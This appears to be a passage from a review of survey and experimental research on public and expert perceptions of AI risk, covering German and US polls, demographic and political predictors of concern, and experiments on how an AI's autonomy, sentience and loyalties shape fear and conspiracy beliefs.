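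AI that "destroys many jobs" scored 49 for risk, but AI that "threatens my professional future" scored only 15. About 23% of participants had retired, which explains some of this gap. Still, most participants had jobs, and they seem to have seen automation mainly as a problem for other people. That fits poorly with the idea that people find job loss alarming because they fear for their own worth, at least in Germany before the end of 2024.

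### How risk and benefit predict overall value

Brauner and colleagues found that they could predict a statement's overall value almost perfectly from its risk and benefit scores. Their regression, a method that finds the best-fitting weights for each predictor, amounts to

overall value ≈ 1 − 0.50 × risk + 0.71 × benefit.

For loss of control, this gives 1 − 0.50 × 57 + 0.71 × (−24) ≈ −45, close to the actual score of −46. A point of benefit counts for more than a point of risk, so a very risky development can still get a good rating if people find it useful enough. Expectancy adds nothing to the prediction, as participants disliked the futures they expected just as much as the ones they didn't.

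Risk and benefit explain 96% of the variation in overall value among the 71 averages, but averaging over some 230 people cancels out most of their individual quirks. Among individual participants, the two predictors explained 82%. This figure may be so high partly because each person supplied all three ratings. Someone with a bad feeling about AI in courtrooms can express it by calling it risky, useless and negative, much as the affect heuristic predicts. Brauner and colleagues conclude that demonstrating AI's benefits is key to better attitudes, but the correlation doesn't show that learning of a new benefit would change people's overall view.

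The equation also allows a rough test of the status explanation. If AI superiority bothers people in a way they wouldn't call either risky or useless, they should dislike it more than the equation predicts. The extra dislike was small for an AI more intelligent than humans (predicted about −20, actual −22) and for an AI ahead of humans in its abilities (predicted −13, actual −15), and participants disliked AI art slightly less than predicted. It was much larger for criminal misuse (predicted −52, actual −66), perhaps because people also condemn crime as wrong. The test's obvious weakness is that participants who felt belittled by a superior AI may simply have marked it as a risk.

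### Where AI experts disagree with the public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, who rated the same statements. On average, the experts saw less risk (19, versus 35 for the public) and more benefit (15 versus −5). They also gave risk less weight in their overall judgement, where benefit counted about three times as much as risk, compared with about twice as much for the public.

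Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so a gap of less than 25 points or so on any one of them could be chance. Some gaps were much larger:

| In ten years, AI... | Expected: public | Expected: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |
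| is more intelligent than humans | 18 | −6 | 49 | 16 |
| independently drives automobiles | 69 | 60 | 36 | −11 |

The experts considered loss of control and extinction much less likely than the public did. They still rated extinction more negatively, giving it an overall value of −81, compared with the public's −43. (The paper's text reverses this comparison.) Brauner and colleagues published the comparison in August 2025, so the experts answered well before the break-ins of 2026 and may think differently now.

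The gap in perceived risk between the public and AI experts was 33 points for superior intelligence, far larger than for loss of control or extinction. It was wider still for self-driving cars, which threaten hardly anyone's idea of what it means to be human. The public saw more risk than the experts in many fairly ordinary uses of AI. Experts' greater familiarity with the technology explains this pattern at least as well as a perceived threat to human pride does.

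A much larger American comparison also found that experts are less worried than the public about some dangers but not others. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 adults for the Pew Research Center in August 2024, and then 1,013 AI experts identified through the programmes of 21 conferences. Similar shares of the public and the experts were extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI (66% and 70%) and bias in AI decisions (55% of each group). The public was more likely than the experts to be this concerned about job loss (56% and 25%) and less connection between people (57% and 37%).

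62% of the experts expected automation to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 33% of the public. But 76% of the experts thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. This may help explain why the experts were more relaxed about changes in the labour market.

Majorities of both groups also wanted more control, again in the everyday sense, over how AI is used in their own lives (55% of the public and 57% of the experts).

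### Misinformation, scams and surveillance

Pew's public put false information ahead of job loss, and so did the participants in a smaller survey that asked about catastrophic dangers too. Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes how Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on psychology and decision-making, asked 403 people in the US about 16 concerns in October 2025. Participants saw the concerns in random order and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Their average ratings gave this order:

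1. Misinformation, including deepfakes
2. Scams and manipulation of individuals
3. Authoritarian control
4. Job losses
5. Concentration of power
6. Autonomous weapons
7. Ceding more and more control to AI
8. Ideological bias
9. Plagiarism of human work
10. Bias and discrimination
11. Inequality
12. Secret use of AI, as in school essays
13. Superintelligence
14. Low-quality AI content
15. Relationships with AI
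16. Suffering of AI systems

The top three concerns were clearly ahead of everything from fifth place down. Many of the others were too close together to rank with confidence, so ceding control, in seventh place, belongs roughly in the upper middle. All the concerns except AI suffering averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned").

The top three fears all involve people using AI to deceive or dominate other people. Fears about privacy fall under authoritarian control in this list, whose definition includes pervasive surveillance. The German participants gave similar prominence to crime and surveillance, and this agreement is more convincing because Brauner and colleagues used different statements in a different country. The results differ more on job loss, which ranked slightly above ceding control in the American survey and slightly below loss of control in the German one. Neither gap is large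 enough to show which fear is stronger.

The wording of the two most relevant items complicates the comparison with catastrophe. "Ceding control" meant that AI would gradually take over more decisions, and the longer description gave examples such as online advertising and video recommendations. A participant could be extremely concerned about this without ever having imagined an AI that escapes from its developers. The superintelligence item described an AI that "drastically surpasses human cognitive abilities" and gains the power to shape civilisation, so it mixed superiority over humans with loss of control. If either were what people consciously feared most about AI, the item should have ranked higher than thirteenth. However, the definition called superintelligence hypothetical, and people may worry less about a danger described that way.

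Travis M. also reports a test of whether more information would raise concern. About half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each danger, while the others also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence mentioned "the end of all life on earth". Average concern over the 16 items was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the ranking probably doesn't depend much on participants overlooking details, although the average could hide a larger effect on one or two items.

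People in this survey worried more about AI's effects on society than on themselves. Before they saw the list, 55% expressed high concern about its effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. The German participants rated personal risk, so those who fear for society but feel safe themselves may have given lower scores. The close link between personal and social risk in the German data doesn't rule this out, because ratings can rise and fall together while one set stays higher.

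### Fear of AI in human occupations

People may also fear AI because it seems unfit for a particular role. Dong, Conway and colleagues tested this idea in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* with 10,000 people, 500 from each country. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists.

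Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States (above 64) and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China (below 53). AI judges were the most or second-most feared in all 20 countries, which fits the high risk Germans saw in AI that administers justice. AI journalists were the least or second-least feared in 17.

Dong and colleagues explain fear of AI as a mismatch between the qualities a role needs and the qualities AI could have. They asked participants how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good worker should be in occupations such as doctor and judge, and how far AI "at its full potential" could have each quality. If a participant thinks a care worker should score 90 for warmth and 70 for competence, and that AI could reach 40 and 85, then AI meets the requirement for competence but not for warmth. Counting the requirements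 AI meets gives each occupation a score from 0 to 8. If their explanation is right, fear should fall as this score rises.

Fear was only about one point lower on the 100-point scale for each additional match, and the number of matches explained just 0.4% of the variation among individuals' answers. Matches explained 40% of the variation in national averages for each occupation, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the figure dropped to 15% once they allowed for some occupations being more feared than others everywhere. The predicted pattern was absent in China, Japan and Turkey, and the account greatly underestimated the fear of AI judges. People may object to being judged by a machine however fair it is, or they may have reasons that the eight qualities don't capture.

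Participants were slightly less afraid of AI when it had the human qualities that a job requires. The mismatch account predicts this, but the superiority strand of status threat predicts the opposite, because it holds that people fear AI that might equal or surpass them. Participants' ratings of AI's potential, on their own, also had no significant relationship with fear.

In a model that also included job requirements and matches, people who saw more potential in AI were slightly more afraid, as one would expect if they felt AI threatened their status. But people who set higher requirements for human workers were also more afraid. People who tend to give high ratings on every question would produce both results without feeling threatened. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who already dislike AI may deny that it could be warm or sincere.

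### What the questionnaires leave out

Surveys can rank only the dangers that researchers choose to include. Clearer Thinking's list left out data centres, which Travis M. notes became more prominent in public debate during the study. Advanced AI has also received little study. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes from 2011 to 2025 and found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's, was almost absent from the empirical studies.

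Surveys give human status even less direct attention. To compare it with loss of control, a survey would need statements such as "AI makes human achievements seem less worthwhile" or "AI makes people feel less special", alongside equally plain statements about machines that no one can stop. Neither the 71 German statements nor the 16 American concerns include anything like this. The mild ratings for superior intelligence are therefore weak evidence against the status explanation, because someone can admire an intelligent machine, expect it to be useful and still feel less special.

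Even in an accurate ranking, the top-ranked fear may not be the one that makes people alarmed about AI in general. In Clearer Thinking's data, people who worried more about any one of the 16 dangers also tended to worry more about all the others, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. So a person's high rating for deepfakes may come partly from a general unease about AI that has some other source.

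A fear can also rank high but have little effect on someone's overall view of AI. A retired teacher, for example, might be extremely concerned about AI scams and only somewhat concerned about superintelligence. She expects her bank to deal with scams and sees no reason to stop AI development because of them. Her weaker fear of superintelligence may still make her want a pause, because her bank can't protect her from it.

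## Who is more alarmed, and what predicts it

Women are consistently more worried about AI than men, and people who use it or expect science to solve problems are less worried than others. Age and education predict worry less consistently. In the United States, conservatives were warier of AI in 2021, but Democrats are now more likely to say it is developing too fast. Most of these differences are small, and nearly all the evidence is correlational, which makes it hard to tell what causes them.

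### Cultural values and perceived benefit

O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) tested whether broad values predict views of AI better than traits such as age and income alone. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* they surveyed 3,524 US adults in the spring of 2021, along with 425 master's students who had just taken an AI course, most of whom worked in technology. They measured four values:

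- Individualism: the belief that people should look after themselves without help or interference from society.
- Egalitarianism: the wish for more equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or power.
- Risk aversion: caution about risks in life generally.
- Techno-scepticism: discomfort with new technology and distrust of the people who develop it.

They then fitted a structural equation model to the public's answers. This is a set of regressions estimated together and usually drawn as a diagram with arrows. Here the arrows run from values and demographic traits to perceived benefit, and from all of these to support for using AI, for managing it carefully and for government regulation. Fitting the model sets the strength of each arrow so that the model reproduces the correlations in the survey as closely as possible.

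Techno-sceptics were less supportive of using AI. Individualists, egalitarians and risk-averse people were more supportive, although the last two groups are usually warier of new technologies. The model may help explain the result for risk aversion, because it compares people who are equally sceptical of technology and so leaves out any caution that takes the form of techno-scepticism.

Techno-scepticism is also very similar to the attitudes it predicts. Two of the scale's four statements are "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" and "I am worried about where all this technology is leading". Anyone who agrees with those will probably say much the same about AI. The first statement resembles a fear of losing control, but none of the four is about human uniqueness or worth, so the scale can't show which of the two explanations predicts attitudes better.

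Perceived benefit strongly predicted support for using AI, but had little to do with support for governing it. The full model explained 20.1% of the variation in support for government regulation. Without the paths from perceived benefit, it still explained 19.0%, but without the paths from the cultural values, it explained only 8.4%. The results for "careful management" were similar.

This makes sense if people who agree about the benefits disagree about the government. Suppose a nurse and a businessman both support using AI and expect it to save many lives by diagnosing diseases early. The nurse wants a public agency to test the software first, while the businessman thinks the agency would only delay it. Older and more conservative respondents fit the same account, since they saw less benefit in AI and were less keen on using it, yet also supported government regulation less. City dwellers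 and people with higher incomes were keener on both using AI and regulating it.

On a five-point scale, the technology students were 1.17 points more supportive of using AI than the public, but their support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points. A poll that treated support for regulation as a sign of alarm would therefore rate the students about as alarmed as the public.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed the directions of the arrows in their model. For example, they assumed that seeing benefits leads people to support AI, but people who already like AI may be quicker to call it beneficial. The researchers acknowledge that a model with different arrows could fit the data equally well.

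### Experience, knowledge and trust

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) measured worry more directly in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*. In May 2024 they asked 1,330 US adults how concerned they were about eight possible developments, including faked photos and audio clips meant to sway an election, AI scams, threats to their own job and robots that become conscious. None was about humans losing control or dying out. The average concern was 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

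The table shows regression estimates of how each trait relates to people's answers when the other traits stay the same. Each estimate is a difference in points on one of two seven-point scales. For the statements, education, income and religiosity, it is the difference for each step up that item's own scale.

| Trait or belief | Concern about AI | Support for developing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Has used an AI tool such as ChatGPT | −0.26 | +0.86 |
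| Science can overcome almost any problem | −0.17 | +0.22 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | +0.22 | −0.07 |
| Silicon Valley should be free to innovate | −0.17 | +0.38 |
| Woman | +0.27 | −0.36 |
| Education | −0.03* | +0.08 |
| Income | +0.04 | −0.03* |
| Religiosity | +0.08 | −0.01* |
| Republican | +0.03* | +0.08* |
| Democrat | −0.01* | +0.05* |

\* Not statistically significant.

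Using AI is much more strongly linked to supporting its development than to worrying less about it. Many users apparently want the technology to advance but still worry about scams and faked photos.

Of the beliefs in the table, caution about releasing AI has the strongest link with concern. Someone who strongly agrees that scientists should understand all the problems before AI is released scores about 1.3 points higher on concern (6 × 0.22) than someone who strongly disagrees. However, that statement is about AI, so it partly measures the same worry. The statement about science is more informative because it is more general.

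Knowledge of AI seems to work in the same direction as use. Palm and colleagues describe a series of German studies in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and greater benefits. They also describe a survey in which familiarity went with more support for self-driving cars and robotic surgery, but not for autonomous weapons. This exception may arise because people who know what a weapon can do have better reasons to fear it.

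Attitudes to AI also vary with trust in the people behind it. In earlier research that Palm and colleagues summarise, Americans who trusted scientists and technology companies to act responsibly were more supportive of AI development, and those who trusted the companies were more willing to let them regulate themselves. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked a national sample to rate scientists on five-point scales. In February 2025, AI scientists averaged 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. Their lowest score, 2.33, was for avoiding unintended consequences. Such widespread distrust can help explain why the public as a whole is uneasy, but it is less useful for explaining why some people are more worried than others.

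Trust in government is more evenly split. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% of adults had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI effectively and 47% had little or none. Registered voters in Fox News polls were more doubtful. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 39% were confident in federal regulation in 2023 and 36% in 2026. It suggests, plausibly, that people might worry less if they thought the government could cope, but these percentages can't confirm that.

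### Does using AI make people less worried?

Palm and colleagues found that people who had tried ChatGPT were less alarmed about AI. Trying it may have calmed them down, but there are two other possible explanations for the correlation.

The first is reverse causation, where worry may keep people from using AI. For example, a woman who fears that AI will leak her medical records may refuse to open ChatGPT.

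The second is confounding, in which a third factor affects both use and worry. Imagine 100 people who love new gadgets and 100 who distrust them. The gadget lovers rate their worry about AI at 3 out of 7 and the others rate theirs at 5, whether or not they have ever used ChatGPT. Now suppose that 80 of the gadget lovers use it, but only 20 of the others do. The average worry is

users: (80 × 3 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 3.4

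non-users: (20 × 3 + 80 × 5) / 100 = 4.6.

Suppose ChatGPT users are 1.2 points less worried about AI only because people who love gadgets are both more likely to use it and less worried. A researcher who compared users with non-users separately among people who love gadgets and people who don't would find no difference. This is roughly what "controlling for" a factor means. Palm and colleagues controlled for several factors, including views about science, but not for occupation. A programmer, for example, may use AI because her employer pays for it and worry less because she already knew how such software works. Controls also don't address reverse causation, in which being less worried leads people to use AI.

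Concern in Pew's polls rose most as ChatGPT spread, which suggests that using AI doesn't calm people a great deal. Walter and colleagues likewise found that Americans viewed AI scientists no more favorably in 2025 than in 2024, though more of them had started using AI. This evidence isn't decisive, because bad news may have cancelled out a calming effect. A better test would give an AI tool to a random half of a group of non-users and compare the two halves' worry a few months later.

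### Gender, age and education

Gender is the most reliable demographic predictor of alarm. The gap between men and women in Palm and colleagues' survey, 0.27 points, is about as large as the difference associated with using AI. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) reports that women rated the risk of relying on AI higher than men did, by about 11 points out of 100 for medical tasks and 10 for driverless cars. Education and income did not account for these gaps.

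Women's greater concern about AI may have little to do with AI in particular. Castelo and Ward note that women tend to perceive more risk in general, and that the gap between men and women disappeared for low-stakes tasks. If women felt more threatened by AI itself, one might expect the gap to persist even for tasks such as choosing songs.

Findings on age are inconsistent. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found in *Concern and excitement about AI* that across 25 countries, older adults, women, people with less education and light internet users were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. In the US, however, two Fox News polls about a month apart gave opposite results for age. Balara reported that in December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to prefer slow development. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*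 reported that in January 2026, voters over 65 were more likely to say the use of AI was moving too fast.

The wording probably explains the difference, since opinion can't have turned around that quickly. The December question asked people to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. An older person might think that chatbots are spreading too quickly and still want their country to stay ahead. But wording may not fully explain the difference. In October 2026, AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI in a question that didn't mention China, and people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. Young Americans may also have become warier in the meantime.

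In Palm and colleagues' survey, more educated people were more supportive of AI development but not detectably more or less concerned.

### Have conservatives and liberals changed places?

Some findings on politics and attitudes to AI seem to contradict each other. Castelo and Ward found that conservatives were warier of AI. In their first study, 400 online participants read about AI's abilities and dangers, then rated how risky it seemed and how comfortable they would be relying on it. Participants who were one standard deviation more conservative on social issues were 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with AI for medical tasks and 0.19 less comfortable with driverless cars, holding age, gender, income and education constant. Conservatism alone explained at most 5% of the variation in any of these ratings.

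In a later study, 502 people considered either a driverless car or a music recommender. More conservative participants saw more risk in the car but not in the recommender. Castelo and Ward argue that conservatives are more sensitive to threats, so they object to AI where mistakes would be serious. They acknowledge that conservatives might instead dislike the companies that make AI, which many conservatives regard as liberal.

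By contrast, the Los Angeles Times reported that in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

Following one question over time is the best way to separate changes in opinion from changes in the question. Pew Research Center reported that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. The share of Republicans fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%. Tech Brew (2025) put the Republican lead at about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023. That lead had gone by June 2025, so opinion did shift, but on this question the parties had only converged.

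Walter and colleagues' surveys also suggest that the ideological divide over AI scientists was shrinking. Political ideology explained 7% of the variation in views of AI scientists in 2024 and 2% in 2025, compared with 31% for climate scientists in 2023. Liberals were slightly more positive about AI scientists in both 2024 and 2025, even though Democrats had become as concerned as Republicans about AI in daily life.

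The wording of the questions probably explains much of the rest. Castelo and Ward asked people whether they would rely on AI themselves, while AP-NORC asked about the pace of a whole industry, which is closer to asking about policy. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found in 2021 that conservatives were less keen on both using AI and regulating it, but more supportive than others of using it for predictive policing and autonomous weapons. A conservative could therefore be reluctant to rely on AI personally and still want the military to adopt it quickly.

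By October 2026, the pace of AI had also become a partisan question. President Donald Trump, a Republican, opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to put a high priority on competing with China. Some Republicans may therefore have said the pace was fine because of their views on Trump or China, regardless of how dangerous they thought AI was. Most people in both parties still wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

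Question wording can't explain the whole gap between the parties, because Democrats also look more negative on a broader question. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, Democrats (61% unfavourable) and independents (64%) were among the groups with the worst opinions of AI. Most likely, Democrats did become more negative after 2021 and Republicans' lead in concern disappeared, while questions about pace make the new gap look larger than the difference in fear. Even in August 2023, when Republicans were still clearly more concerned on Pew's question, voters in the two parties were about equally likely to tell YouGov that AI could someday threaten the human race. Party seems to predict what people want done about AI better than whether they think it is dangerous.

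### Beliefs about how AI will develop

Two people with similar values can still disagree about how dangerous AI is because they expect different things to happen. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for such differences in arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show popular with scientists and technology executives. It uses language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, then compares optimists with pessimists. Human reviewers checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

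On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, such as whether good AI systems could contain bad ones, and 26% were about forecasts. Another 19% were about current facts, and 11% were about values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee control of a system that rewrites itself, and that a single failure could be irreversible.

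Pessimists argued mostly about loss of control. Their most common argument was that a superintelligent AI would pursue goals that left no place for humans, and another was that technology would outpace human oversight. Optimists replied that there was no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that people design AI and so needn't give it dangerous drives. On AI companions, guests disagreed more about what counts as a real human relationship. That is closer to a worry about human uniqueness, but the sample was too small to show that values and definitions mattered more in that debate.

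Podcast guests don't represent the public well, because they have usually thought hard about AI, and many of them build it or write about it for a living. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that what guests say on air may also differ from what convinced them. The small share of guests' disagreements that concern values doesn't contradict the survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, because a person's distrust of technology may affect which forecasts sound plausible to them. A difference in values can therefore appear in an argument as a disagreement about the future.

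Some people may also be calm because they misjudge how fast AI will improve. University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* describes two experiments with several hundred Americans by Nathan Meikle, an assistant professor of business, and his co-author Bryan Bonner. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Meikle's example is a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times. Most people's instinct is to take the billion, but the penny grows to

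$0.01 × 2⁶⁴ ≈ $184,000,000,000,000,000.

(The university's article gives the figure as "more than 184 billion dollars", which is too low by a factor of about a million.) If AI's abilities grow similarly, people who expect steady progress will be surprised by how soon AI overtakes them.

Participants resisted the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves, so poor intuition about doubling wasn't the only problem. Meikle's explanation is that people persuade themselves humans will remain superior because they want it to be true. If he is right, a threat to human status could make people less alarmed about AI, because the easiest way to protect their sense of superiority is to deny that machines will surpass them. People who explain public alarm in terms of status usually assume that such a threat increases it.

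However, the experiments tested judgements about AI's capabilities, so they don't establish that correcting the bias would frighten anyone. Someone who learns that progress is faster than she thought may look forward to better medicine. It also isn't clear that the public expects less from AI than specialists do. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, ordinary participants considered AI more likely to exceed human intelligence within ten years than the academic experts did.

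## Experiments on AI autonomy and loss of control

If people fear AI because humans might lose control of it, they should worry more after reading about an AI that acts on its own. Several research teams have tested this by describing fictional AI systems, varying how independent they seemed, and comparing readers' reactions. Independence makes AI seem slightly more harmful, but it also changes what kind of being readers think the AI is.

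### An assistant that switches itself on

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults recruited online. They wanted to separate autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) from sentience (the capacity to sense and feel), which stories about AI usually combine.

Every participant read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and searches for and summarises information. In Experiment 1, half the participants learned that Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts completely independently of others. In an example, a breeze cools the room, and Corion switches itself on, abandons its calculations and spends a long time reading about wind and heat. The other half learned that Corion can never turn itself on. In their version of the example,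 it stays off until someone needs a calculation.

Experiment 2 used the same breeze scenario but varied whether Corion was sentient. In one version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the cool air and stayed content long afterwards, while in the other it felt nothing. Experiments 3 and 4 combined the descriptions, so Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

All participants then read about a day at work in which Corion's boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime. They answered questions about Corion and about AI in general. The researchers measured perceived harm with three statements, such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". They measured support for bans with three more, including one in favour of a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans".

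| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 254 | 256 | 741 | 1,451 |
| Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Rise (d = 0.28) | Not tested | Rise (d ≈ 0.24) | Rise (d ≈ 0.11) |
| Effect of autonomy on support for bans | None detected | Not tested | None detected | None detected |
| Effect of sentience on perceived harm | Not tested | Rise (d = 0.32) | None detected | None detected |
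| Effect of sentience on support for bans | Not tested | Rise (d = 0.30) | Fall (d ≈ 0.15) | None detected |

For the last two experiments the paper gives F, a statistic that compares the difference between groups with the spread within them. With two groups of about equal size, d is roughly 2 × √(F / degrees of freedom). For autonomy and perceived harm in Experiment 3, that is

2 × √(10.44 / 737) ≈ 0.24.

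Autonomy raised perceived harm all three times, which makes a fluke unlikely, although the result in Experiment 4 was only just statistically significant. Weighting the three effects by sample size gives a rough average:

(0.28 × 254 + 0.24 × 741 + 0.11 × 1,451) / 2,446 ≈ 0.17.

With an effect of that size, a randomly picked reader of the autonomy text would see more harm in AI than a randomly picked reader of the other text about 55% of the time. The effect is modest even though readers clearly noticed the difference in autonomy. In Experiment 1, they rated the autonomous Corion at 75 out of 100 for autonomy and the other Corion at 12.

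The results for sentience were much less consistent. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the spread of ChatGPT between the second and third experiments may have changed reactions, or that Experiment 3 may have confused people by labelling autonomy and sentience as separate things. They removed the labels for Experiment 4, but sentience still had no detectable effect on perceived harm.

Pooled across all four experiments, the average effect was d = 0.70 for autonomy and 0.90 for sentience. These averages cover seven outcomes, including how autonomous, sentient and mindful Corion seemed and how well people thought AIs should be treated. The effect of autonomy on fear alone was about a quarter of the 0.70 average.

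### Why perceived harm and support for bans can come apart

The autonomy text made participants see AI as more harmful but did not increase their support for bans. Yet in all four experiments, participants who saw more harm in AI also tended to support bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

Part of the answer may be simple arithmetic. Suppose that perceived harm causes support for bans and accounts for the whole correlation. In Experiment 1, the correlation was 0.51 and the autonomy text raised perceived harm by 0.28, so support for bans should have risen by

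0.51 × 0.28 ≈ 0.14.

The actual rise was 0.12, almost exactly as predicted, but a sample of 254 is too small to distinguish it from chance. In Experiment 4 the predicted rise was only about 0.06, and even 1,451 people are too few to detect that reliably. A small increase in fear may produce an even smaller increase in support for bans, so the experiments don't establish that fear of autonomous AI has no effect on that support.

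The content of the bans probably matters too. Someone who finds a self-starting assistant creepy has no particular reason to want a ban on AI-enhanced humans. She might conclude that this one product, Corion, needs a better off switch. Pauketat and colleagues similarly suggest that one AI's capacities may have little effect on what people want governments to do. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that views on regulation also depend on people's broader values, which reading a single paragraph is unlikely to change.

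### Is it the independence or the mind?

The autonomy text was about independence, but it also made Corion seem to have more of a mind. In Experiment 1, participants rated the autonomous Corion much higher on thoughts and feelings combined (d = 1.47) and on the capacity to feel (d = 1.30). Both effects are several times larger than the effect on perceived harm. Perhaps participants were uneasy about a machine with an inner life and hardly thought about whether anyone could control it.

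Experiments 3 and 4 varied sentience separately from autonomy, which helps to rule out the explanation that people find any machine with a mind threatening. The sentience text raised Corion's perceived mind more than the autonomy text did (a d of about 2.5 versus 0.8 in Experiment 3, and about 2.0 versus 0.7 in Experiment 4), but only the autonomy text raised perceived harm.

Sentience may still cause some fear indirectly. In Experiment 2, where readers were told nothing about autonomy, they saw the Corion that could feel as far more autonomous (d = 1.64). They apparently assumed that a machine with feelings would have a will of its own. An exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 also suggested that sentience makes AI seem more harmful by making it seem more autonomous.

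This is decent evidence that independence itself makes AI seem more harmful, but it doesn't settle whether people dislike independence because it's dangerous or because it makes machines too much like humans. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier research in which people felt more threatened when nonhumans shared capacities that seem uniquely human, such as autonomy, than when they shared capacities that animals also have, such as feeling pain. They acknowledge that their measures of harm and policy support don't separate physical or economic threats from threats to human uniqueness. Złotowski and colleagues measured these two kinds of threat separately for autonomous robots, and Stein and colleagues have linked aversion to autonomous technology to both control and uniqueness.

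### Whose interests the machine serves

An AI can also be independent of its user while obeying someone else. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) varied how much instruction an AI needed and whose interests it served. They call the second quality interdependence, which is high when the AI's interests match its users'.

The main outcome was belief in conspiracy theories about AI, meaning claims that malicious groups secretly use AI to do harm or that AI itself is plotting against humanity. In a survey of 300 Americans, these beliefs were more common among people who considered AI more autonomous (a correlation of 0.32) and less common among those who thought its interests matched those of humans (−0.19). The beliefs were not significantly related to how intelligent people thought AI was (0.09).

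Zhao and colleagues then ran three experiments. In two, people read about ShopWise, which recommends products in a shopping app. In the other, they read about ChatBanker, a banking chatbot. Some versions needed instructions or information from users, while others worked without them. The AI was designed to serve either its users or the company behind it. The table gives average agreement with the conspiracy statements on a seven-point scale.

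| Experiment | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Serves users | Serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopWise, 400 Americans | 2.83 | 3.74 | 2.97 | 3.61 |
| ChatBanker, 400 Americans | 2.59 | 3.13 | 2.60 | 3.10 |
| ShopWise, 797 people in the US and China | 2.73 | 3.43 | 2.70 | 3.45 |

All the averages are below the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to disagree with the statements even when the AI was autonomous. Still, autonomy raised agreement by between half a point and almost a full point, a larger effect than Corion's autonomy had on perceived harm. This may be partly because participants answered questions about ShopWise or ChatBanker itself, while those who read about Corion had to generalise from one assistant to all AI.

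The researchers also asked how much the AI made people fear for society. In the American and Chinese experiment, this fear rose by 0.48 points when ShopWise was more autonomous and by 0.97 when it served the app's developers instead of its users. Whose interests the AI served also mattered more than autonomy in the ChatBanker experiment (0.55 points compared with 0.21), but less in the first ShopWise experiment (0.34 compared with 0.65). People seem to care at least as much about who benefits from an AI as about how autonomous it is. This fits the polls in which more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

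The conspiracy scale can't separate those two fears. Zhao and colleagues wrote some statements in which governments or companies use AI against people and others in which the AI is the culprit. In their survey, agreement with the two kinds correlated so strongly (0.78) that they combined them. Some of the statements are also not very far-fetched. For example, many well-informed people would agree that governments and corporations use AI to monitor people constantly and infringe their privacy, without believing in any secret plot.

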